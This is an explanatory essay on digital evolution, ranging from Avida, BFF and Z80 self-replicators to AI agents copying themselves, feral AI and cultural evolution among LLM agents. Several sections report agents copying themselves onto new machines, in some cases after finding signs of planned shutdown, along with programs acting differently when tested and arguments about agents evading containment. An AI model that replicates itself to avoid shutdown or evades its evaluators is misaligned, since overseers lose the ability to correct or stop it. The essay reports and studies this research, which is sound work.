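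A population can survive crossing the threshold. Bull and colleagues stress that a less fit but more robust type displaces the fittest one, and that the population goes extinct only if no type can replace itself. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that, in a simple model, crossing the threshold is much like selection for a more robust species.

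### Organisms that passed a test by not replicating

Lehman and colleagues recount an unexpected problem that Ofria ran into while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to measure robustness without the organisms also evolving to replicate faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, he had Avida pause and run the new organism alone in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. Avida destroyed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

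Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. This let them survive the test and then replicate quickly in the main population.

His first countermeasure was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness in their inputs to perform the speed-boosting logic functions only some of the time. An organism that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without showing its extra speed, and it could still benefit from the function afterwards. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so if one passed, its unmutated descendants were not tested.

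Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population, rather than relying on a separate test, and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer escape removal by replicating slowly in the test and quickly in the main population.

The evasive behaviour spread under two conditions. Fast replication was an advantage in the main population but fatal in the test, and the test either differed from the main population in a way that a program could respond to or sampled too little of the program's behaviour. Neither condition requires a motive, so AI systems that mislead human evaluators may not have one. Ofria could also measure what he cared about directly, which those evaluators often cannot do.

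### Altruism towards relatives

Avida's organisms can also evolve to help one another at a cost to themselves. Biologists usually explain such altruism with a rule that W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s. As Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) put it in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, altruistic behaviour becomes more common when

*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the fitness the altruist loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. A gene for helping can spread even though it harms its bearer, if enough of the help goes to others that carry the same gene. Waibel and colleagues found that altruism in simulated foraging robots depended on all three quantities.

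Clune and colleagues tested the idea in Avida by adding instructions for donating energy. A donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50. Unlike Lenski's organisms, these reproduced sexually, by mixing two genomes, so a parent and its offspring had a relatedness of about one half. If energy translated directly into fitness, *rb* − *c* would be 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20, well above zero.

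Donation to parents and offspring spread in 50 trials, until organisms made nearly the maximum of 100 donations each. In a separate experiment without this option, selection worked against donating to random neighbours. That is a little surprising, because offspring stay close to their parents and neighbours are often related. The results for kin held as long as the recipient gained at least about three times the energy the donor lost. With a relatedness of one half, Hamilton's rule would suggest a threshold of two, but the rule is about fitness rather than energy, and it assumes weak selection.

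Programs and humans share no genes or code, so their relatedness is zero and the rule becomes −*c* > 0, which is never true when helping has a cost. Kin selection therefore would not favour programs that help humans, even if it favours programs that help their own copies. Helping humans would have to bring some return, such as the support that people direct to helpful lineages in Lo and Zhao's model.

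When Clune and colleagues let organisms donate to any neighbour whose genome was at least about 85% similar, this largely replaced donation to kin. Each organism made about 90 donations based on similarity and fewer than ten based on kinship. In Michigan State University's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* (2010), Clune explains that relatives sometimes lack a shared gene and strangers sometimes have it, so overall similarity can be a better guide than kinship.

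Biologists use the term "green beard" for a gene that gives its bearers a visible marker and makes them help others with that marker. In Avida, an organism qualified for green-beard donations if it had made at least one itself. The researchers expected this more precise method to do better than donating based on similarity, but selection favoured similarity. Making one donation was enough to receive many, so organisms that gave the minimum did better than generous ones.

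To check this, the researchers raised the entry requirement to 25, 50 and then 100 donations. Each time, organisms evolved to give only about as much as the rule required. A fixed standard for good behaviour may have the same effect on any replicator that benefits from meeting it.

Green-beard altruism beat the alternatives when the requirement was 100, the most the system allowed. It also won when organisms donated only to others that gave exactly as often as they did. Under that rule, a mutant that gave less lost access to generous partners, and high levels of giving lasted for thousands of generations.

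## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a replicator that a person wrote, so neither can show whether one would appear unaided. Researchers have tested this by filling a computer's memory with random code and letting the pieces run on one another. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs, although nobody had written one or scored the programs. Cicala and colleagues credit several earlier studies from the 1990s with producing replicators from random code.

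### The odds of finding a replicator by chance

Random code is more likely to contain a replicator if the language allows replicators to be short. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes a search through all of the roughly 209 billion possible eight-instruction Avida programs. Only 914 could copy themselves, about one in 229 million, and no shorter program could.

Longer random programs were more likely to copy themselves. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, or about one in 17 million. A longer program has more room for the instructions needed for copying, and many of the others can be almost anything.

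These odds depend on the language. As the same paper points out, replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". Avida's language does not go quite that far, but it does have an instruction for copying.

### The BFF experiment

BFF is a variant of Brainfuck, a programming language from 1993 with eight instructions. Brainfuck keeps a program and its data apart, but BFF puts both on one tape, a row of 64 bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), so a running program can overwrite itself or its neighbour. Ten of the 256 possible values act as instructions. Four move two heads left or right along the tape, two raise or lower the number under a head by one, two copy a number from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. The system skips all other values.

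The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 tapes filled with random bytes. The system then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two tapes at random and joins them end to end, making a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined tape from the first byte until the program ends or reaches a step limit.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, whether or not they have changed.

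The simulation also occasionally replaces a byte with a random one. It never adds or removes tapes, so a program can become more common only by overwriting others.

In *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, Agüera y Arcas told the physicist Sean Carroll that his first version had only seven instructions, and that an average interaction at first ran about two operations. After a few million interactions, he said, the average jumped into the thousands.

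The researchers detected the change by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. They compared the compressed size with the size predicted from byte frequencies alone, so that a soup in which one byte had merely become common would not count. They also gave each of the soup's 8.4 million bytes a unique label that was copied along with the byte. The number of different labels collapsed when replicators took over.

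Replicators took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, an epoch being one round of pairings across the soup. Without background mutation, they took over in about half of the runs. The tapes change one another's bytes when they interact, which provided enough variation for replicators to arise.

### Why a partial copier spreads

Five instructions are enough to copy a tape, provided that one head (the read head) starts on the first byte of the first tape and the other (the write head) starts on the first byte of the second:

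| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| `[` | Starts the loop, unless the byte under the read head is zero |
| `.` | Copies the byte under the read head to the write head's position |
| `>` | Moves the read head one place to the right |
| `}` | Moves the write head one place to the right |
| `]` | Goes back to the start of the loop, unless the byte under the read head is zero |

The first pass copies byte 1 of the first tape over byte 1 of the second. The next pass copies byte 2, and after 64 passes the two tapes are identical. The loop then continues until the program reaches its step limit, with the read head moving into the second tape and the write head returning to the start of the first. The tapes no longer change, because each byte is replaced with an identical one.

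If the 21st byte of the first tape is zero, the loop stops after copying 20 bytes. If those 20 include the loop, the second tape now has a working copier followed by 44 bytes of its own, without the zero that stopped the first copier. If those 44 bytes are random, there is an 84% chance that none of them is zero, in which case the second program will copy its whole tape the next time it runs first. A program can therefore spread without copying all of itself, as long as it copies the loop.

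In the original BFF, the heads start in a less convenient position, both on the same byte. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced one replicator that copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

Even a single copy instruction can have a small advantage. Agüera y Arcas told Carroll that it sometimes copies another instruction, whereas a byte that is not an instruction cannot copy anything. Instructions therefore become more common before any complete replicator exists. His Nautilus article *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024) describes a run in which imperfect replicators were overwriting one another after about 2 million interactions, and a program that copied its whole tape took over at about 5.6 million.

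The takeover is sudden because the growth is exponential. Suppose a copier makes one copy whenever it runs first, which is about half the time, and loses nothing in its other pairings. While copiers are rare, their number grows by half each epoch. At that rate, a single tape would have more than 131,072 descendants after 30 epochs. In practice growth slows before then, because copiers increasingly meet other copiers.

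### A simpler explanation

Agüera y Arcas at first argued that self-copying programs arose mainly through symbiosis, in which short pieces of code joined into larger ones that copied themselves better, and that random mutation mattered far less. In July 2026 he and several colleagues tested a simpler explanation and largely withdrew that claim for BFF. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that random changes to isolated programs could produce replicators at least as quickly as interactions between programs, if the researchers chose the right mix of bytes.

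The new study used a test that could detect a single replicator, whereas the 2024 experiment could detect replicators only after they had taken over the soup. The test runs a program next to a tape of random bytes, uses the contents of the second half as the next program, and continues for five generations. It repeats this with different random tapes and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same in at least three of the repeats. A program counts as a replicator if that number is 48 or more.

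The researchers then compared BFF with programs that they simply drew at random:

| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before finding a replicator |
|---|---|
| Running BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
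| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because, in this version of BFF, numbers on the tape set where the heads start. Heads that start 64 places apart are at matching positions on the two tapes, as in the loop above. *From Entropy to Information* had already explored how a favourable mix of instructions raises the odds of finding a replicator in Avida.

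Drawing a new program changes all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction in BFF changed only about 1% to 2% of them before the takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried changing about 1% of the bytes at a time. They had to test an average of 440 million programs to find a replicator when all values were equally likely, and 19 million when the proportions were taken from BFF. Both are much slower than BFF. Only the two mixes that the researchers designed were faster, at 4.1 million and 990,000 programs.

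Random mutation therefore beats BFF only with help from someone who knows the language, but that is enough to show that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. Random search is 17 times as fast when it uses bytes in the proportions BFF writes them as when it uses all bytes equally. This supports part of Agüera y Arcas's earlier account, because interactions do seem to fill the soup with more promising material.

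The researchers tested the symbiosis explanation by limiting how far programs could build on earlier combinations, cancelling any interaction that joined pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over. Some appeared even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could change only by raising or lowering bytes one step at a time.

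Programs must still interact for a replicator to take over. If every program changes in isolation, a replicator may appear by chance, but it has no other programs to overwrite and will sooner or later mutate into something else. Natural selection needs a shared space in which replicators can leave copies.

### Computation is not enough

In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas suggested that life arises wherever there is an environment that can support computation, a source of noise and enough time. One of his team's experiments counts against this view. It used SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can express any computation, including self-copying programs, but none arose in the team's runs. Agüera y Arcas told Carroll that in such cases self-copying programs probably take too long to arise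 for anyone to observe them.

Other systems would never produce a self-copying program, however long they ran. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, proved that this can be true even of a system capable of any computation. Their example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once according to a rule that looks only at neighbouring cells. Heads move along the row, and each can carry out any computation. If two heads come close together, both halt. Each head also marks the cells it visits, and any head that meets another's marks halts. A head can therefore carry out any computation in its own part of the row, but it can't pass anything on to another head or build a new one.

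The proof shows that replication is impossible in the automaton even by a weak standard, which requires only that a pattern of limited size change over time and go on to produce any number of copies. Replication also does not require universal computation. Cotler and colleagues point to an 86-cell pattern, designed by Chris Langton, that copies itself but cannot carry out arbitrary computations.

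The result shows that computation, noise and time are not always enough. It is weaker evidence against the fuller version that Agüera y Arcas gave Carroll, which also required interactions, because the automaton works by preventing interactions.

Cotler and colleagues also question how fully programs in a soup replicate. John von Neumann's self-copying machine had to copy its instructions and also build a new copying machine. A BFF tape copies only its code, and the interpreter that runs the code is always there. BFF therefore shows that a replicator can arise without a designer or a fitness score, but people wrote the language and the rule that brings tapes together.

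### Rewarding replicators for algebra

BFF's replicators ran thousands of operations per interaction to copy themselves and resist damage, but none of these operations were useful to people. Cicala and colleagues asked what would happen if doing useful work gave programs more chances to copy themselves.

The experiment used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine language of the Z80, a processor from 1976. It divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2*n*, *n*² + *n* or *n*³. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplying, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition. Before a program could interact, the system tested it on three values of *n*. A program that got all three right interacted with a probability of up to 1.0, and any other program with a probability of 0.3. The experimenters chose what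 to reward, but each program still had to copy itself.

The first replicators to spread used a method called Load–Push. One instruction loads two bytes and the next writes them into the neighbouring program. Without a loop, copying 32 bytes takes 16 such pairs, which fill the whole program and leave no room for code that does algebra. As these replicators spread, the population could solve fewer polynomials, despite the reward for solving them.

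A more compact kind of self-copying program later replaced the earlier ones. It used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needed as few as four bytes. That left up to 28 bytes for code to solve the polynomial, and the number of solutions recovered and then kept growing.

LDIR replicators also survived mutation better. Changing one of their spare bytes does not affect copying, whereas a Load–Push program needs every pair to copy itself. This is probably why LDIR took over even without the algebra test. Robust organisms likewise took over in Avida at high mutation rates. With the test, LDIR took over considerably faster, because a program that could both copy itself and solve its polynomial interacted more often.

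The reward for algebra had a larger effect on how programs reproduced when the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs then evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. This method consistently replaced Load–Push when the reward was present, but the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs without it.

### Programs that recognised the test

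The researchers also penalised slow solutions. A program that passed the test interacted with probability

1 − *C* × (steps used / 512)

where *C* sets the size of the penalty. With *C* at 0.3, a program that used all 512 steps had a probability of 0.7, and one that stopped after 51 steps had a probability of 0.97. As the penalty rose, programs used fewer steps, mainly by halting as soon as they had the answer.

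A few programs also behaved differently when the system was testing them. One of the processor's registers always held zero during an interaction, but during the test it held the value of *n*, which was zero in only one case out of sixteen. Some programs evolved to check this register and skip copying themselves during the test, when the system would have discarded the copy. In two programs the researchers analysed, the same two bytes served as part of a memory address during the test and as the LDIR instruction during an interaction.

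Ofria's Avida organisms had also evolved to behave differently when tested. This defeated the purpose of the test, whereas the Z80 programs still gave the right answers, just in fewer steps.

### The cost of evolving the copier

When the researchers sealed the grids off from one another, programs never got beyond linear formulas such as 2*n*, but they solved quadratic and cubic ones when 5% of pairings drew from the whole population. The successful lineages had often passed through grids that had already solved particular easier problems, much as EQU in Avida built on simpler functions. Giving the whole population a single polynomial worked much less well, even though this put 32 times as many programs on the problem.

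Programs also solved problems less often when they had to copy themselves. In another set of runs, the system copied the first program of each pair over the second, so programs needed no copying code. They could use all 32 bytes for algebra, and the copies were exact. On average, these populations solved the quadratic problems in more than 96% of runs, compared with about 50% to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic problems, the success rates were 21% to 31% with built-in copying and 4% to 7% without it. However, programs that had to evolve their own copying found a wider variety of ways to reach the solutions.

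## Computer viruses and AI agents that copy themselves

The programs in Tierra, Avida and BFF could run only inside a simulation, but computer viruses and worms have spread across ordinary computers for decades. A virus inserts itself into other programs or files, while a worm copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. In recent tests, AI agents have also copied themselves. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. If such agents escaped human control and kept reproducing, they would be what Boudry and Friederich call feral AI. Whether they would evolve depends largely on whether copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, which is mostly not the case for malware.

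### Why malware rarely evolves unaided

Ray wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms were "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". For that reason he did not count them as alive, and he doubted they ever would be. Malware easily meets two of Lewontin's conditions, because copies inherit everything and some programs spread much better than others. It has difficulty meeting the third, variation, because computers copy files exactly and a random change to machine code nearly always breaks it.

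The Word macro viruses of the 1990s are a partial exception. They were written in Microsoft Word's own scripting language, and Word sometimes corrupted a macro while copying it. Some of the damaged viruses could still spread and passed the damage on, so antivirus researchers had to treat them as new variants. This is heritable variation from a copying error, which Ray thought malware lacked. But such errors are much more likely to disable part of a virus, or to scramble the pattern that scanners use to detect it, than to add a new ability.

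Virus writers can also build the variation into the program. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, mentions viruses that mutate their own code to evade antivirus software. These changes are usually only a disguise. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami and Péter Ször observed that new versions of malware kept the core function of their ancestors and changed only in appearance. The disguise may not even be heritable. If a virus picks a new one at random each time it copies itself, its offspring look no more like their parent than like any other copy. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, selection then cannot act on the disguise, because one that happens to fool a scanner is lost in the next copy.

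Nearly all the useful changes to viruses have come from people. Antivirus companies find a pattern in the code of a known virus and delete the files that contain it. The versions they don't recognise survive, and authors who see which ones survived can build on them. In terms of Price's equation, defenders produce much of the covariance between a trait and copying success, and authors produce most of the remaining change. New tricks for avoiding detection usually appear because somebody understood how the scanner worked. Ray's claim therefore holds quite well for a virus left to itself, but malware as a whole keeps adapting because its authors keep changing it.

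### Agents that copied themselves when told to

Copying an AI agent means copying both the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and the scaffolding, the software that turns the model's output into commands and reports the results back to it. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave 32 models the same scaffolding and tested whether each system could make a working copy of itself. They chose models whose weights anyone can download. A copy of an agent that relied on a proprietary model would stop working if the model's owner switched off the server running it.

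The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it credentials for requesting a second container, a sealed-off virtual computer. The system then had to move its weights and scaffolding into the container, install the software it needed, and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers gave it no list of steps and deliberately left some of the required software out of the installation instructions. A trial succeeded if both programs were running in the new container at the end and the copy answered a greeting.

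Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one of their ten trials, and the two best succeeded in seven each. A model with about 14 billion parameters (numerical weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rates correlated with models' scores on a general benchmark (0.69), so self-copying seems to depend on ordinary skill with computers rather than a special talent. If so, models will gain this ability as they improve in general, even if nobody trains them to do it.

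The experiment is better evidence of skill than of an ability to escape. Both containers were on one server with eight high-end graphics processors, and the researchers supplied the goal and the credentials. They also describe some cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. These cases are more worrying, although the researchers had set up the situation to see whether the agent would copy itself.

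OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions in 2024 and early 2025. They tested their models on separate parts of the task, such as installing a different, freely available model, and found that their models could complete only a few of them. Pan and colleagues suspect that these tests underestimated the models' abilities, perhaps because of the scaffolding, but they can't confirm this because neither company published enough detail about it.

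Evolution needs many generations, so a copy must be able to make copies of its own, and answering a greeting does not show that it can. RepliBench, a set of replication evaluations from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a test of this ability. The agent has to set up working copies across a network of machines, and the evaluators check whether those copies can do the same. Most of RepliBench measures component skills separately, in a sealed environment with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. Models were good at obtaining computing power but weak at replicating onto it.

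*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on an earlier study by Pan's group, points out that the agents in that study could copy themselves to another file system and adjust their approach after errors. But they did not meet the standard for "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model deploys and spreads itself without human control, set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also cite a 2026 study in which models copied themselves onto machines without permission.

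### Small models on cheap devices

The largest models need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Smaller models that anyone can download are harder to control. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They expect the number of copies to double only every few days, but no one would be able to shut them all off from one place.

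The researchers based the warning on several experiments, each of which covered part of the process. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. In another, they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had too little memory to hold the model individually (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

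Zhou and Freeman came closest to testing the whole process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

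The devices in this test required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen in reality. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and directed the copying from a separate server. It was therefore closer to a virus author than to a virus, because the copying depended on its skill while it stayed on that server.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the work as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Kurtzer is right that nothing in the experiment spread independently, but Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged the main limitations, and their warning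 is a forecast about models that do not exist yet. The experiment supports that forecast to the extent that the main obstacle to spreading is copying skill, rather than access to devices or the hardware on them.

### What a copy costs

Tierra's ancestor had 80 instructions of five bits each, or 50 bytes. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes at the common rate of two bytes per parameter, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 37 minutes. Pan and colleagues set the time limits for their trials mainly by how long the files took to transfer. Larger models take up hundreds of gigabytes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts point out that moving so much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious.

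A copy also needs hardware to run on. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes cost about $825 in total and together ran one copy of a model at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes, and a 20,000-token copying job would take more than 14 hours. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy could still become a million in two months, but they would need 15 million boxes.

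When memory and time are this scarce, smaller models have an advantage, much as shorter programs did in Tierra. A model half the size takes half as long to send and fits on more devices. The advantage ends when a model is so small that it makes too many mistakes to copy itself reliably. In October 2026, the models that fitted on cheap devices were still too small to do so.

### Where heritable differences could come from

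When an agent copies its weights exactly, any ability or tendency that depends only on the weights is the same in every copy, so its covariance with copying success is zero and selection cannot change it. One copy may still do better than another because it landed on a faster machine or because language models choose their words partly at random, but its own copies do not inherit these advantages. An agent that installs a fresh download of the standard weights on each new machine would not pass on changes to its weights even if they occurred.

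Memory is the easiest way around this. In some of Anthropic's tests, small models wrote notes for the copies that came after them. Nolan reports that the first generation managed the set-up task 45% of the time, while later generations did so up to 84% of the time. The improvement came from the notes, so the weights could stay the same. This is strong evidence of inheritance but weaker evidence of natural selection, since notes can get better by accumulating even if every copy leaves the same number of successors. Selection would matter if copies with different notes competed for devices. Notes that helped copies spread would then become more common, whatever else they contained.

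Prompts could vary in the same way, as they did in the arithmetic experiments by Pilgrim and colleagues. A prompt or a set of notes takes up a few kilobytes, so an agent can rewrite it with very little computation. The changes it can make are limited, however, because the same model has to read and act on every version.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, changes the weights and can therefore alter abilities and tendencies more deeply. It also takes more memory and computation than running the model, so it is unlikely on a TV box. For now, differences in weights come mainly from people, who release models in many sizes, fine-tune them and share the results. A feral agent that could replace its model with a better one would benefit from this work, much as malware benefits from the work of the people who write it. The agent's lineage would then continue through its notes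 and scaffolding, and the model would be more like a resource it used.

### Whether containment breeds resistance

If some agents do acquire heritable differences and begin to spread, attempts to contain them could act like antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. A measure that removes most copies of an AI but misses a few favours whatever let those few escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make this comparison in a passage that Boudry quotes, and conclude that any imperfect measure is "bound to undermine its own efficiency".

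Copied agents may lack the variation that helps bacteria survive treatment. An infection can contain billions of cells with many different mutations, so a resistant cell may be present before treatment starts. If a thousand agents have the same weights and notes, a measure that works against one will probably work against all of them, just as a scanner that recognises a computer virus can delete every identical copy.

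Containment also doesn't have to be perfect to end an outbreak. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody. The copies will die out if each one leaves fewer than one successor on average, unless a variant that can evade the defences appears first. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies at the start, that each makes five more, and that one new copy in a million happens to be able to evade removal:

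| Share of new copies removed | Successors per copy | New copies made before the population dies out | Chance that an evasive variant appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 6,700 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 81% | 0.95 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 70% | 1.5 | It keeps growing | Close to certain in time |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that strict control selects strongly for evasion. If 90% of ordinary copies disappear, a variant that always escapes leaves ten times as many successors as an ordinary copy, compared with about three times as many if 70% disappear. But strict control also leaves fewer copies in which evasion could arise, and in this example that reduction matters more than the stronger selection.

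The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is realistic only if evasion arises by accident. Bacteria cannot work out how a drug kills them, but a capable agent might find out why other copies keep disappearing, change its methods and leave a note about it. If one new copy in a thousand could do this, the 90% measure would let through about ten evasive variants before the original population died out. The comparison with antibiotics may therefore understate how hard the problem is.

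Boudry accepts most of the argument about containment. He finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, and he expects that it would be very hard to eradicate. But he thinks the result would be a lasting arms race, with malware as the closest precedent. New viruses gain a temporary advantage, defenders learn to recognise them, and after decades neither side has won. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, although he concedes that humans wiped out many large animals in the late Pleistocene. He thinks only an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond could win permanently, and he considers this very implausible.

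The history of malware is reassuring partly because a virus cannot respond when defenders learn to detect it. Its author has to notice, write a new version and release it, which gives defenders time. Agents that revised their own methods would shorten that delay. Defenders also depend on software updates, which cheap devices of the kind Anthropic tested often stop receiving or never get. In other respects, self-copying agents would be easier to fight than malware. A virus can be a few kilobytes long and run unnoticed on almost any computer, whereas a language model is large, slow on cheap hardware and easy to notice when it moves between computers.

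The two sides disagree more about how close this is. Boudry argues that AI has so far evolved only under human control, unlike the virus behind COVID-19, whose ancestors had been under selection in wild animals for a very long time. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that they had compared AI with the pandemic because people knew beforehand how such a virus could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They cite Pan's experiments as a sign that AI systems can already replicate without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also worry that AI systems able to deceive people could use deception to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation.

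Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry doubts that the danger is near but agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal. Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

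If feral agents did persist, selection would act on other traits besides evasion. Boudry notes that natural selection favours viruses for how well they spread, not for how much harm they do. The owner of a TV box that has become very slow may unplug it, so an agent that used only a little of the box's processing power might last longer than one that used it all. This kind of restraint would spread only where people notice the difference. On a device that nobody checks, the agent that used all the power would probably leave more copies.

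## Habits and prompts that spread among AI agents

AI agents can pass on behaviour and text without copying themselves. One agent may read a teammate's code and use the same trick, or save a message to its memory and later send it to another agent. The replicator is then a strategy, a norm or a piece of text, and the model that carries it stays the same. Such replicators need no new hardware, and any agent that reads them might adopt them. They spread easily in some experiments, but it is harder to show that selection shapes them. Outside the laboratory, people have done much of the copying.

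### Transmission and selection

A habit is transmitted when one agent picks it up from another. Selection also requires some versions of the habit to leave more copies than others because of what they do. A version may spread by helping the agents that have it survive longer or attract more imitators. It may also spread without helping them, as a chain letter does when it contains an instruction to forward it.

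A habit can also become common without selection, either by luck or because the model keeps changing it in the same direction as it is passed on. If every agent that rewrites a strategy makes it a little kinder, the population becomes kinder even if kind agents leave no more successors than others.

In the arithmetic markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents dropped out about as often when the market charged for tokens as when removal was random. But selection under token charges left only 1.3 founding lineages on average, compared with 6.7 under random removal, because the same few prompts kept winning. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

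### Cooperation in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents could develop a norm of helping one another. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round they met in pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, could give up any part of what it had. The recipient got twice that amount. Donors and recipients then swapped roles and met new partners. No two agents met more than once, so none could repay a favour directly.

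If every agent always gave everything, half the agents would have 30 units after the first round and the other half would have none. Holdings would then double in each of the remaining 11 rounds, so after all 12 rounds half the agents would have 61,440 units and the average would be 30,720. But an agent that keeps its resources gains an advantage over those that give, so generosity can last only if agents treat generous partners better than stingy ones.

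Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and it depends on reputation. In a simple model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, donors help only those with a good record of helping others. Free riders cannot spread if

*qb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the donor, and *q* is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with reputation in place of kinship. Because the donor game doubles every gift, *q* has to be above one half. From the second round on, each donor saw how much the recipient had last given and to whom, along with up to two earlier gifts in the chain.

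In the simple model, agents that help everybody do just as well as those that refuse to help free riders, and once indiscriminate helpers are common, free riders can return. A stable norm therefore also has to protect the reputation of a donor that refuses to help a free rider. Donors can apply such a norm only if they know how the recipient's earlier partners behaved, which is why the longer chain of gifts matters.

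The six agents with the most resources survive to the next generation, and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer receives the survivors' strategies and final scores, with an instruction to create its own strategy by modifying this advice. The experiment continues for ten generations.

Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents ended up with fewer resources over the generations in all five of their runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made gains in several runs and then lost them. Claude's success seemed to depend on how a run began. First-generation Claude agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources in the successful runs, but 44% and 47% in the two failures. One first-generation Claude agent opened with a gift of 40%, while one from the tenth generation opened with 62% and gave less to partners that had been stingy. The GPT-4o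 agents chosen for the same comparison opened with 20% in the first generation and 6% in the tenth.

Vallinder and Hughes considered several explanations for Claude's success. Its agents were more generous from the start, though only slightly more than Gemini's, and they seemed better at punishing free riders. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, so selection favoured generosity, but the effect looked weak. Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors that advised them, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. This tendency in the model could change the level of cooperation even if survival were random.

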